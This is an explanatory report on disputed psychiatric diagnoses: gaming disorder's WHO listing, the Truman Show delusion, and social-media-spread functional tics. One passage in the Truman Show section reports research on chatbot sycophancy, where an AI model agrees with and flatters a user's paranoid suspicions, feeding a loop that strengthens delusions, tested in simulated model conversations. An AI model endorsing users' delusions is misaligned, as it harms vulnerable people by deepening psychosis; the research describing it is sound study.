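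Rumpf's co-authors included John Saunders, an addiction specialist and the lead author of an earlier paper on the harms of gaming disorder. The group based its case mainly on patients seeking help. In Germany, the number of specialised services for internet-related disorders, including gaming, had quadrupled between 2008 and 2015. Requests for help with gaming had doubled in five years at Geneva's university hospital and risen by more than 60% in a single year in Hong Kong, though the Geneva and Hong Kong figures were unpublished. Achab told Humphreys about a 22-year-old patient who had dropped out of school, played for 18 hours a day and developed blood clots in his legs from sitting still.

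This man clearly needed help. But demand for treatment shows that people are in trouble but doesn't identify the problem, and it can rise because clinics open or newspapers write about them. German services had grown fourfold before ICD-11 existed, which lends some support to the opposing argument by van Rooij and colleagues that services can grow without a diagnosis, as services for bereaved people have. Japan's first programme for internet addiction opened in 2011, and by 2019 there were 84. Rumpf and colleagues replied that many countries had few services or none, and that insurers could refuse to pay for a condition not in the classification.

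Both sides claimed to be the cautious one, because they feared different mistakes. Aarseth, van Rooij and their colleagues feared a diagnosis that was wrong or too loose. Surveys had classed between 1.1% and 10.9% of players as highly engaged but healthy, and doctors might label some of them as ill. Parents might needlessly restrict their children's play, or send them to the military-style "gaming-addiction camps" that already existed in some countries. The critics also feared that researchers would assume the disorder existed and produce more questionnaires, which the critics believed had happened after 2013.

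Rumpf and colleagues thought that leaving out a real disorder was the worse mistake, because patients who could not pay for their own treatment would go without it and clinicians would have less reason to learn how to provide it. They cited the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. They also argued that the objection about stigma could be made to binge eating disorder, a diagnosis that might stigmatise people who simply eat a lot.

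The two groups of experts were therefore worried about different people. The critics had the stronger case on the quality of the evidence, where Rumpf and colleagues mostly referred readers to earlier replies. But Rumpf and colleagues had the stronger case on what happens to patients in a health system that pays by diagnosis. Neither side estimated how many people would be harmed by the mistake it feared, so the argument could not settle which side was right.

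Rumpf and colleagues also suggested that the disagreement came partly from professional background, because many of the critics worked in media psychology, game research and similar fields instead of clinics. They may be right, but they had interests too, which they disclosed. Most of them sat on the WHO's advisory group on gaming disorder, two were WHO staff and many treated the condition.

### Which criteria the experts would keep

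Castro-Calvo and colleagues tried to replace this kind of exchange with a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see how the others answered, and reconsider their answers over several rounds. They listed 200 specialists, invited 40 and ended with a panel of 29, of whom 24 had both treated patients and published research. They recruited opponents of the diagnosis as well as supporters.

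The panel rated how important each DSM-5 and ICD-11 criterion was as a feature of the disorder, as a way to separate problem players from healthy ones, and as a predictor of whether the problem would last. On each count, the researchers accepted a criterion if at least 80% of the panel called it very or extremely important, and rejected it if no more than 20% did. The panel's opinions had stopped changing after three rounds.

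| Criterion | Feature of the disorder | Separates problem from healthy play | Predicts persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DSM-5** | | | |
| Preoccupation | 76% | 31% | 31% |
| Withdrawal | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Tolerance | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Loss of other interests | 83% | 55% | 59% |
| Continuing despite problems | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Deception | 10% | 17% | 14% |
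| Escape | 24% | 10% | 31% |
| Serious loss | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| **ICD-11** | | | |
| Impaired control | 93% | 93% | 83% |
| Priority over other activities | 83% | 79% | 76% |
| Continuing despite consequences | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| Significant impairment | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The panel accepted only three of the nine DSM-5 criteria for every purpose. It rejected tolerance and deception outright, and rejected escape as a way of telling problem players from healthy ones. The ICD-11 items did far better. Only priority over other activities fell short, missing acceptance by one vote as a way of telling the two groups apart. Of the criteria that panel members proposed themselves, the panel accepted damage to physical health, such as severe loss of sleep, as a feature of the disorder, but could not agree on craving.

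Eleven of the 29 experts belonged to the WHO's advisory group, so they were partly assessing their own work. Their votes do not explain the clearest results, however. Twenty-seven panel members rated impaired control highly as a feature of the disorder, and only two rated tolerance highly. Even if all 11 advisers voted with the majority both times, so did 16 of the other 18 experts. A larger problem is that a Delphi study can only measure opinion. Castro-Calvo and colleagues say that theirs did not validate any set of criteria, and that researchers still need to test the criteria on patients.

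### Lobbying for and against

The games industry campaigned openly against the diagnosis. When van Rooij and colleagues' paper was about to appear, the Entertainment Software Association, which represents American games companies, used it to call for a halt to the WHO's plans (Health Policy Watch, *Video Gaming Industry Issues Attack On WHO's Proposed Gaming Disorder Classification*). In 2019 the association went much further than the paper had, stating that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive". Van Rooij and colleagues had called the evidence too weak to support a diagnosis, which does not prove that no disorder exists. They reported no conflicts of interest, and the scholars who signed the 2016 letter had said they took no money from the industry. Rumpf and colleagues still worried that companies would use such arguments the way the tobacco industry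 had once used scientific doubt.

Governments disagreed about recognising gaming disorder. Health Policy Watch's *Including Gaming Disorder In Official WHO Classification Receives Civil Society Support* reports that the United States objected to its inclusion at a WHO meeting, while civil society groups spoke in favour of it. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that certain countries were under pressure to formalise the disorder, but gave no evidence that this had influenced the WHO's experts. Three of the WHO's four expert meetings took place in East Asia, where public concern about gaming was high. These locations are consistent with such pressure having influenced the WHO, but it could also have chosen them because the clinics treating gaming problems were there.

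The industry and the American government failed to stop the listing. It is unknown whether other governments helped bring it about, but they did not need it to restrict gaming. South Korea, for example, had already barred children from playing online between midnight and 6 a.m., a measure that van Rooij and colleagues say had a negligible benefit.

### What followed adoption

Vladimir Poznyak, the WHO official in charge of the work, predicted in 2019 that listing gaming disorder in ICD-11 would help with diagnosing and treating the condition and monitoring how common it is. So far there is little evidence of these benefits. *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder*, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, says that there is still no good population-wide data on diagnoses and that no popular questionnaire has been clinically validated. Some countries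 do not use ICD-11 or do not recognise the disorder. In the United States, where insurers still use ICD-10, the listing has had little effect on insurance payments.

Recent follow-up research raises doubts about the diagnosis's stability, one of the American Psychiatric Association's high-priority validators. Musetti and colleagues describe a study by Hong and others in which 60.4% of participants with the diagnosis had a different result a year later. The overall rate hardly changed, so prevalence can stay steady even when many individual diagnoses change. Hong's team thought the many mild cases in their sample might explain the result. If so, clinicians should be slow to diagnose mild cases and should apply the impairment requirement strictly.

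Other findings are mixed. A study of 2,846 young adult players and 746 e-sports players found that loss of control and continuing to play despite problems were the symptoms most closely tied to the rest, which supports the WHO's choice of features. Christopher Ferguson, one of the 2018 critics, and his colleagues analysed data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that gaming symptoms were better understood as a consequence of other disorders, notably mood disorders and ADHD. Their sample probably comes from the same heavily used data that the critics had complained about, which would mean the study is not an independent test.

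The WHO's decision may have encouraged treatment research, but controlled trials began more than a decade earlier, so it is unclear how much the listing contributed to their growing number. The treatments are still not very specific to gaming. Susumu Higuchi, who runs Japan's best-known clinic for the condition, told Humphreys that he combines cognitive behavioural therapy with social skills training and physical activity. Musetti and colleagues mention a craving-related difference in brain connectivity that was reversible after successful treatment. This change could reflect recovery from an addiction or simply less time spent playing.

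Experts still disagree about the diagnosis. The Jyväskylä guide says, without giving a source, that roughly half of them support using it in clinics, and that nobody can yet tell whether it has done more good than harm. *Who seeks treatment for gaming?* (2025) reports that critics still want more studies of people who seek treatment and fewer surveys of healthy players, as van Rooij and colleagues did seven years earlier.

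### Why the two organizations disagreed

Timing explains only a little of the difference. The WHO had six more years of research to draw on than the American Psychiatric Association had for DSM-5, but the association has since had access to all of it. Charles O'Brien, who chaired the group behind the 2013 decision, told Humphreys in 2019 that the association was reviewing the classification and could change it, but in 2026 the disorder was still in Section III.

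The options open to each organization mattered more. The association could set gaming disorder aside for further study, but ICD-11 has no category for tentative diagnoses. The WHO could have adopted hazardous gaming alone, letting doctors record and count risky play without it declaring a new illness. But this would not have given patients a diagnosis to show an insurer, which was a large part of what Rumpf and colleagues wanted.

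The two organizations also judged different definitions. The WHO's definition requires all three features, which makes a mistaken diagnosis of a keen player less likely than under the DSM-5 checklist.

The WHO and the American Psychiatric Association also judged proposed diagnoses by different criteria. *Revised compulsive sexual behaviour disorder in the ICD 11* (2022), which covers gaming disorder and three other conditions, explains that new ICD categories typically serve to improve health statistics, help clinicians recognise and manage an important condition, and stimulate research into treatment. These are benefits that a diagnosis might bring once it exists, whereas most of the association's validators concern whether the condition is distinct in the first place. A disorder can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. Nancy Petry, who had helped to place internet gaming disorder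 in Section III and had listed the research it lacked, was among those who backed the WHO in 2018.

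## The Truman Show delusion

People with the Truman Show delusion believe that hidden cameras are filming their lives for an audience and that the people around them are actors. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite overwhelming evidence against it. This one is named after *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. Unlike gaming disorder, the delusion has no entry of its own in the DSM or the ICD.

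Joel Gold, a psychiatrist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, met his first patient with the delusion in 2003, according to *The Truman Show Delusion*, Pacific Standard's review of a book he later wrote with his brother Ian, a philosopher. He saw more over the next couple of years. In *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012), the brothers described five patients who believed that their daily lives were being broadcast as something like a reality show. One had travelled to New York to check whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a plot twist in his show. D'Agostino, Castelnovo and colleagues (2014), who report a similar case in *The reality show*, note that all five had psychotic or mood disorders that psychiatrists could already diagnose.

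The series cannot show how common the delusion is, because nobody counted the other patients with psychosis whom Gold saw. He worked in several of Bellevue's psychiatric departments and ran its psychiatric emergency room, so he saw a great many such patients and picked out the few whose stories matched the delusion.

The Golds called the delusion novel, but also "primarily persecutory in form", which places it in one of psychiatry's oldest categories. They did not claim the film caused it. In *An Interview with Sean King O'Grady and Dr. Joel Gold* (2025), an episode of the podcast *I'm Fine. How are you?*, Joel Gold said that three of the five had mentioned the film, mainly as a quick way to describe what was happening to them. Some people had similar experiences before it came out. A notice from McGill University (2012) nevertheless introduced the delusion to the public as a "mental illness"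 named after the film.

### A patient in Milan

D'Agostino and colleagues describe one patient in detail, a 32-year-old man in Milan. In 2010 he turned up for work at the wrong time, insisted he was on the right shift and accused everyone of being part of a joke, or possibly a conspiracy. An ambulance took him to hospital, where doctors admitted him against his will. He told the staff almost nothing for weeks. His parents described ten years of slowly growing fears and suspicions, and for the previous six months he had been afraid they would poison him. An uncle had died in an asylum after a long psychotic illness.

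The first antipsychotic drug made no visible difference. A second helped somewhat, and the patient went home after nearly a month. Only then did he gradually tell his doctors that a large television audience was watching him and commenting on his actions, that his parents were not his real parents, and that his friends and relatives were following a script.

He could also describe how it had started. At first, ordinary details seemed to carry hidden meaning, and even a stranger's sneeze frightened him. Then, two years before he was hospitalized, while looking at a photograph of himself from February 2001, he suddenly became convinced that the September 11 attacks had been staged for him and that he was a puppet in a reality show.

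After the patient's second compulsory admission in 2011, doctors diagnosed schizophrenia and eventually prescribed clozapine, another antipsychotic. Three months later, his symptom score had fallen by about 53%, but he still believed he was part of a game with hidden cameras.

Apart from his belief about the cameras, this is a recognisable case of schizophrenia. The evidence psychiatrists would check for a new diagnosis, including family history, course of illness and response to treatment, all fits schizophrenia. Little can be concluded from one patient, but nothing about his illness required a new name.

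### Form and content

Psychiatrists distinguish between the form and the content of a delusion. The form is the general kind of belief. In a persecutory delusion, the patient believes that other people mean him harm; in a grandiose one, that he is extraordinarily important; and in a delusion of reference, that ordinary events carry messages meant for him. The content is the particular story, which can change while the form stays the same. Joel Gold's example of this in grandiose delusions is that few men at Bellevue now think they are Napoleon, but one might say that Jay-Z is waiting outside with a million-dollar contract.

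The Truman Show delusion combines all three forms. Patients believe that a cast is deceiving them, which is persecution, and that the world cares enough to watch them, which is grandeur. They also take everyday events as evidence of the show, which is reference. Pacific Standard describes a patient called Albert who took a thumbs-up from anyone as a secret sign that they were in on the show. He hid in the United Nations building because he thought the camera crews could not follow him there.

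This distinction explains how the Golds could call the delusion new without proposing a new disorder. Its content was new, since nobody could believe they were on a reality show before such shows existed. But a new diagnosis must avoid substantial overlap with existing ones, and when patients with schizophrenia have a delusion with new content, the schizophrenia diagnosis already covers it almost entirely. D'Agostino and colleagues likewise treat the delusion as a combination of known themes.

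In *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a weakness in the argument. If every new technological theme counts as new content for an old form of delusion, no theme could count against the theory. They suggest that researchers should predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies. Some psychiatrists also think that modern technology does more than rename old fears, because its hidden workings and its ability to act at a distance resemble what psychosis already feels like.

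Evidence beyond the content of the delusion could have shown that the Truman Show delusion was a separate disorder. For instance, patients might have recovered within weeks after they stopped watching television, or consistently failed to improve on drugs that help other people with delusions. Neither pattern has appeared. Bokhari and colleagues found no evidence that technological content changes the response to antipsychotic drugs, but a trial showing that it makes no difference would be stronger evidence.

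A rise in the total number of people developing psychosis would also have been relevant, mainly to whether reality television caused harm. If it only supplied a theme, Truman delusions should have replaced other delusions without changing the total. If it made people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, first episodes of psychosis should have become more common as the programmes spread. The five cases, all from one hospital, could not show whether the total had changed.

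### Signs before psychosis

The strongest case for giving the Truman experience its own name came from London. *'Truman' signs and vulnerability to psychosis* (Fusar-Poli, Howes and colleagues, 2008) described a 26-year-old postman who felt that people around him were acting and keeping a secret from him. The world seemed slightly unreal, as if he were the hero of the film. He was never fully convinced of this, so he did not have a delusion, but his symptoms met the criteria for an "at risk mental state", which carries a 25–45% chance of psychosis within a year.

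Over the next nine months he developed grandiose and persecutory delusions and disordered thinking, and doctors diagnosed schizophrenia. The antipsychotic quetiapine cleared the delusions, but he could not go back to work. Fusar-Poli and colleagues called the early cluster of symptoms "Truman syndrome" and reported that it was a common complaint at their clinic for people who might be in the first stage of schizophrenia.

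Some of the same researchers later looked for these symptoms more systematically. Madeira, Bonoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and implications of Truman symptoms in subjects at ultra high risk*, found them in half of 26 people at high risk of psychosis and in none of 14 healthy volunteers. They concluded that the symptoms might be specific to people at high risk. But with only 14 volunteers, the true rate among healthy people could be nearly one in five. The comparison also left out people with depression or anxiety, whom a doctor would most need to tell apart from those heading for psychosis.

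Within the high-risk group, people with Truman symptoms had more general psychiatric symptoms than the others, but did not differ significantly in day-to-day functioning or on the standard interview for psychosis risk. The feeling of living on a film set may therefore be a useful warning sign of an already recognized illness.

### Whether culture affects who falls ill

The Golds think that culture may help cause delusions as well as shape their content. They propose that people have a "Suspicion System", a mental faculty for spotting others' bad intentions, and that delusions can arise when it becomes too sensitive. Pacific Standard compares this to a smoke detector that goes off when someone is frying an egg. If they are right, a society that gives people more reason for suspicion could in principle cause more psychosis.

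Their best evidence comes from migration. Schizophrenia was markedly more common among Norwegians who moved to the United States, which suggests that social surroundings can affect who becomes ill. But migration can bring isolation, poverty and hostility together, and people who emigrate may differ from those who stay, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a television genre. Pacific Standard's reviewer goes too far in the other direction, writing that people who have never encountered reality television or constant surveillance are "effectively immunized" against Truman syndrome. They may be protected from that particular delusion, but as the reviewer concedes, they can still develop psychosis.

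### Machines in earlier delusions

Delusions drew on the technology of their time long before television. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed his enemies were controlling him with an "air loom" powered by magnetically charged gases.

A century later, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk found that delusions about such machines were common in schizophrenia. In *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919), he wrote that patients described boxes, cranks, wires and batteries with which their enemies put thoughts into their heads, removed thoughts or moved their bodies. When a machine showed them pictures, it was usually a magic lantern or a cinema projector. As popular knowledge of science spread, patients used every force known to technology to explain how the machine worked.

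Tausk also noticed that many patients had the same complaints but did not blame a machine. Some blamed hypnosis or telepathy, while others felt that they had changed and blamed nobody. He concluded that the strange sensations came first and that patients began to blame a machine later, to explain them.

One of Tausk's patients, Natalija A., was a 31-year-old former philosophy student who believed that an electrical machine made in Berlin was controlling her. She said it was shaped like her body and that she felt the blow when someone struck it. She believed the man behind it was a professor whose courtship she had rejected, and that he had first tried to influence her by suggestion and turned to the machine only when that failed. Tausk's theory that such machines stand for the patient's body, especially the genitals, depends on Freud, but his observation about the order of events doesn't.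 He admitted that he had never seen the whole sequence in one patient. The man in Milan later described something close to it, with a vague sense of strangeness first and the television show afterwards.

Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) tested the idea more systematically in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*. They randomly selected 120 records of patients with schizophrenia on their first admission to Ljubljana's psychiatric hospital and noted what each patient's delusions were about. The sample included ten records from each decade, according to Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008). Delusions with technical themes, and delusions of outside influence and control, became more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. The increase was much larger after television.

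Three features of the study limit what it can show:

- With ten records per decade, a single patient moves the result by ten percentage points.
- The records show what doctors wrote down. In the 1950s Slovenian psychiatrists were also learning the ideas of Kurt Schneider, who had listed symptoms he considered typical of schizophrenia, and those symptoms became strikingly more common in the records afterwards. His list includes the feeling that outside forces control one's body or mind, so part of the rise in control delusions may reflect doctors looking for them. This is a less likely explanation for the technical themes.
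- Because the researchers took the same number of records from every decade, they could not tell whether schizophrenia itself had become more common.

Delusions of persecution and self-reference also increased markedly after 1941, when Slovenia's political regime changed. This complicates the Golds' view that the broad categories of delusion are stable, because even if the same categories persist everywhere, the share of patients in each can change considerably.

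In more recent records, delusions still often involve new technology. Bokhari and colleagues describe an American programme for people with psychosis in which 104 of the 201 patients with delusions mentioned new technology. The odds of a technological theme rose by about 15% a year between 2016 and 2024, although the data were compatible with an increase of only 1% a year, and staff may have become more likely to ask about technology. Psychiatrists have also described delusions about the internet in people who had never been online and, more recently, delusions about AI in people who had not used it.

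### A machine that answers back

Reality television could supply a delusion's theme, but it could not respond to the person who had it. A man who believes that a newsreader is signalling to him sees the same broadcast as everyone else, and the newsreader never learns what he suspects. But if he tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him, it replies to that claim and may support it.

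Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* how this could turn into a loop. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot may therefore endorse it confidently and sympathetically, and the user may state it more strongly in the next message. The chatbot then bases its next answer on the whole conversation, including the stronger version.

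To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but not that it occurs in people. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the results do not show how often an ordinary chatbot would do so.

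If the loop does occur in people, the comparison with the Truman Show delusion may still hold for diagnosis, but it fails for harm. A chatbot could make an ordinary persecutory delusion start earlier, grow stronger or last longer. Changing the chatbot's replies could also change the outcome, whereas taking reality shows off the air would probably have left the same patients with delusions about something else.

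An interactive technology can also weaken a delusion. Bokhari and colleagues describe a case from 2005 in which a clinician and a patient with a delusion about the internet went online together, tested the belief's predictions and found them wrong.

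## Tic-like behaviours spread by social media

Around 2020, clinics in several countries began to see teenagers, mostly girls, who had suddenly started making dramatic movements and shouting words or phrases. Many behaved like people in popular videos about Tourette syndrome, a condition that begins in childhood and causes tics (sudden, rapid, repeated movements or sounds). The increase was large enough to appear in clinics' own counts, whereas the Truman Show delusion was reported a few patients at a time.

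Doctors came to call the symptoms functional tic-like behaviours. A functional neurological symptom is a movement, weakness or seizure that does not match any known nervous system disease or damage. The term does not imply that the patient is faking.

Doctors from two London children's hospitals, Great Ormond Street and the Evelina, warned of an "explosion of tics" in *COVID-19 related increase in childhood tics and tic-like attacks* (Heyman, Liang and Hedderly, 2021) and called for systematic data. Over the winter of 2020–21, their centres were receiving three or four referrals of this kind a week, a pace that would double the usual referral rate if it continued.

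*A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) collects figures from other clinics. At a children's hospital in Sydney, the share of tic patients with functional tics rose from 2% in 2018 to 36% in 2021. Such a share can also rise because fewer people come in with ordinary tics, but at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, new cases of ordinary tics barely changed, from 114 before the pandemic to 112 after it began, while new functional cases rose from 2 to 17.

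These numbers are small and come from specialist clinics, which attract unusual patients. For a broader view, Jack, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of tics*, counted new cases of tics among children and young people in English primary care records from 2015 to 2021. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rise among teenage girls was more than fourfold.

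### Telling it apart from Tourette syndrome

Specialists knew that Tourette syndrome typically begins at five or six, affects three or four times as many boys as girls, and starts with simple tics such as blinking, which spread from the face down the body over several years. The new patients were mostly teenage girls, and many had gone from no symptoms to severe ones within days.

Their movements were also more elaborate. They threw objects, hit themselves or other people, swore, and repeated whole phrases. Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022), in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*, examined 32 such patients in Hannover, who had an average of 2.2 simple vocal symptoms and 18.8 complex ones. (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, in their *Correction* (2025), lowered the second figure from 43.)

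These symptoms resembled those in the videos more than those of Tourette syndrome. *Tourette syndrome research highlights from 2021* summarises an analysis of popular TikTok videos about Tourette's. More than half showed obscene words or gestures, 46% included phrases of more than three words, and 28% showed self-injury, all of which the analysts considered highly unusual for Tourette syndrome. *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics* describes an early case series in which six teenage girls had all watched the same British TikTok creator, and some made that creator's specific movements and noises.

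Associated conditions differed too. *Differentiating tics and functional tic-like behaviours in children and young people* (Liang, Pronin and colleagues, 2026) compared patients at Great Ormond Street who had either tics or functional tic-like behaviours, but not both.

| | Functional tics (40 patients) | Tourette syndrome or other chronic tics (64 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 98% | 23% |
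| Median age at onset | 13 | 5 |
| Relative with tics | 7.5% | 47% |
| Anxiety | 70% | 50% |
| Depression | 25% | 8% |
| Autism | 68% | 34% |
| ADHD | 35% | 44% |

The family history is the most persuasive of these differences because the American Psychiatric Association gives high priority to this kind of outside evidence, though the clinic relied on what families volunteered. Age and sex are weaker evidence because they may have influenced the diagnosis. If a doctor diagnoses functional tics partly because the patient is a teenage girl, a study of that doctor's patients will find mostly teenage girls. Andersen, Cavanna and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Examination of the Clinical Diagnosis of Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, point out that most studies do not report how doctors reached the diagnosis, so readers cannot rule this out. Liang and colleagues answer that their patients were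 diagnosed before any official criteria existed. But Liang had co-written the 2021 warning, so her clinic already had an idea of the typical patient.

### The registry and the European criteria

*The spectrum of functional tic-like behaviours* describes 294 patients from an international registry that pooled cases from ten specialist centres. Of these patients, 87% were female and 97% were adolescents or young adults. Symptoms peaked within a month in 70%. Most patients had complex movements (85%) and complex vocalisations (81%), and 66% had an anxiety disorder. Fewer than a fifth had an ordinary tic disorder beforehand.

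Specialists then agreed on a case definition, which Pringsheim, Ganos and colleagues (2023) published in *European Society for the Study of Tourette Syndrome 2022 criteria*. It has three major criteria:

1. the symptoms began at the age of 12 or later;
2. they developed rapidly, typically over hours to days;
3. the patient has at least four of nine listed features, such as more complex tics than simple ones, no gradual spread down the body, and new tics appearing regularly.

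The two minor criteria are psychiatric problems such as anxiety or depression, and other functional symptoms. A case is clinically definite if the patient meets all three major criteria, and probable if the patient meets two major criteria and one minor one.

A clinic in Birmingham applied the criteria to 105 patients it had already diagnosed, and 84% met them. This does not show how many people with Tourette syndrome the criteria would pick out by mistake. Andersen and colleagues worry about such mistakes because some people with severe Tourette syndrome also swear, injure themselves or develop tics late.

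Even specialists find it hard to tell functional tics from primary tics by sight. In *Distinguishing functional from primary tics* (Rigas, Mainka and colleagues, 2023), eight experts watched videos of 24 adults. Their agreement on the diagnosis was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.51 once they also had each patient's history, including the age and speed of onset. A doctor who sees only the movements is therefore likely to get some cases wrong.

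### Videos, the pandemic or prior vulnerability

Kirsten Müller-Vahl, a psychiatrist in Hannover, and her colleagues argued that this was a mass sociogenic illness, in which symptoms spread through a connected group without a physical cause. Earlier outbreaks had involved people who met in person. In 2011 and 2012, for example, 18 adolescents and one young adult developed tic-like symptoms at a high school in Le Roy, New York. The Hannover group proposed that symptoms could now spread through videos instead of physical contact, and called this "mass social media-induced illness". They regarded the presenter of a popular German YouTube channel about Tourette's as, in effect, the first case. Of their 32 patients, 29 had watched the channel before falling ill.

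Two facts about Germany support them. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (Martindale and Mink, 2022) dates the German rise to June 2019, well before the pandemic. Half of the Hannover patients were female, while most clinics elsewhere reported around nine in ten. Müller-Vahl's explanation is that the German presenter was a man and the leading influencers in Denmark and the English-speaking world were women. She proposed this after seeing the figures, but pandemic stress alone would not obviously produce such a difference.

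Others put more weight on the pandemic and on patients' existing problems. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Functional tics* links the rise mainly to anxiety and says videos could be reinforcing the symptoms. In a Danish study, 79% of patients with functional tics had experienced a trigger such as bullying, exams or family conflict just before they fell ill, compared with 13.5% of those with Tourette syndrome, though doctors may have asked the first group about stress more carefully. Functional movement disorders of all kinds also increased. American specialists saw 60% more new patients with them in the first eight months of the pandemic, and only 4 of these 45 patients had tics. Videos about Tourette's are unlikely to explain the other 41 cases.

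Estimates of how many patients had watched tic videos vary widely. The figures below come from Gary and colleagues and leave out studies that included only patients who had seen such videos.

| Patients | Had seen tic content online |
|---|---|
| Calgary, 20 patients | 100% |
| Denmark, 28 patients | 96% |
| International registry, 294 patients | 57% |
| Birmingham, 105 patients | 50% |
| Minnesota high school, 8 patients | 38% |
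| Catania, 11 patients | 36% |
| Sydney, 22 patients | 18% |

Even the high figures mean little without knowing how many healthy teenagers had watched the same videos. Researchers in Calgary found no significant difference in exposure to tic content among 35 patients with functional tics, people with Tourette syndrome and healthy volunteers, though the study was too small to exclude a modest effect. Because the same clinic had earlier reported 100% exposure, the result suggests that such videos were by then hard for a teenager in Calgary to avoid.

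In Minnesota, all eight girls had seen tics in person, and public health investigators concluded that the girls had probably picked them up from one another. Videos were therefore not necessary for every case, though they could still have been the source for the first girl.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society's podcast *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness* (2026), Müller-Vahl called the videos "only a triggering factor" that determined the symptoms, and said that without them her patients would probably have developed some other illness. If so, the videos shaped the patients' symptoms roughly as reality television shaped the content of delusions. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the videos. Even so, the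 videos may have done harm, since a teenager who hits herself and shouts obscenities in class may be worse off than one with a less conspicuous illness.

### No new diagnosis

The condition did not get its own entry in the DSM or the ICD, because both already include functional neurological disorder. Its family history, course and response to drugs distinguished it from Tourette syndrome, but did not show that it was a new disorder.

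The fit is imperfect because both manuals require a positive sign, a finding incompatible with the disease that the symptoms resemble. For a functional seizure, this can be a normal recording of brain activity during the attack. Andersen and colleagues note that nobody has found a reliable such sign for tics, partly because ordinary tics vary so much and partly because researchers do not fully understand their causes.

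Distinguishing these behaviours from Tourette syndrome mattered for treatment. Of 122 registry patients who took standard tic drugs, 73% to 89% did not improve, depending on the drug. Psychotherapy may help, but Gary and colleagues found no randomised trials.

Most patients improved. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 of the Hannover patients about 26 months after their first assessment. Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved and four were unchanged. Those who had cut down on social media did no better than the rest, so videos may start the symptoms without keeping them going. However, the researchers did not ask what the patients were watching. *Time is ticking for TikTok tics*, a study of 56 adolescents at Boston Children's Hospital, found that up to 79% improved, regardless of treatment.

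Other follow-ups were less encouraging. At the Evelina, only 14% of 43 patients had recovered fully after an average of 2.6 years, and 40% had developed additional functional symptoms.

It is unclear whether new cases declined after the peak. Recovery among known patients does not show that fewer people were falling ill, and Gary and colleagues' review of 39 studies contains no count that would settle the question.

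### Hacking's looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the way classifying people can change them, which can in turn change the classification. For example, a person who receives a diagnosis may think and act differently because of it, and if enough people do, experts may have to revise the diagnosis.

Most of the Hannover patients arrived asking whether they had Tourette syndrome. Müller-Vahl thinks that believing they had it made their condition worse, because people who read about Tourette's learn that they can never stop their tics. That expectation may prolong the symptoms, much as expectation seems to produce symptoms in some people who feel ill near electromagnetic fields. A few patients phoned the day after she corrected the diagnosis to say that their tics had gone, and 11 of the 30 in the follow-up said that knowing the right diagnosis had helped.

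The definition of Tourette syndrome also changed. Before the pandemic, specialists accepted that it could involve obscene, violent or very complex tics. Andersen and colleagues observe that many specialists now treat these as signs that the tics are functional, which leaves a narrower and milder picture of Tourette's. Andersen and colleagues think this picture may be more accurate, but that researchers have not yet justified it.

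This last step is the best documented part of the loop. The effect of the label on patients is harder to establish. Hartung and colleagues found that accepting the new diagnosis made no detectable difference to recovery, but only one patient had rejected it, so there was almost no comparison group. The videos also showed the movements together with the label, so patients may have just copied the movements.

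### Why clinics noticed

Great Ormond Street dates its rise in cases to December 2020, and the London warning was published within about six months. Clinics could react quickly because they already knew how many tic patients to expect and what those patients were like. The Calgary clinic had kept a registry since 2012, and the Boston clinic could show that the number of ordinary tic cases had stayed level. Nobody had a comparable count for the Truman Show delusion.

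The symptoms also made the syndrome easier to recognise. A teenage girl who abruptly starts shouting phrases from a video stands out in a clinic where most patients are younger boys who blink and sniff. If the videos had instead caused a similar number of extra cases of ordinary anxiety, clinicians would not have noticed them among the many anxious teenagers of 2020.

There are also few tic specialists, and many of them know one another. The London hospitals published their warning jointly and then combined their cases with those of a hospital in Calgary, and the international registry followed. This didn't require a regulator or a formal reporting system, but it did depend on someone connecting the clusters, since Müller-Vahl's group had reported German cases in 2020, the first of them from 2019.

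Individual patients waited longer to have their condition recognised. *Pathways to care for young people diagnosed with functional tic like behaviours* (2026) found that patients in Britain often went back and forth between general practitioners and specialists first. The clinics were much better placed to spot the surge than to explain it, because they had years of records on tics but none on what teenagers were watching. They had to rely on patients' memories to investigate the videos.

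## Electromagnetic hypersensitivity

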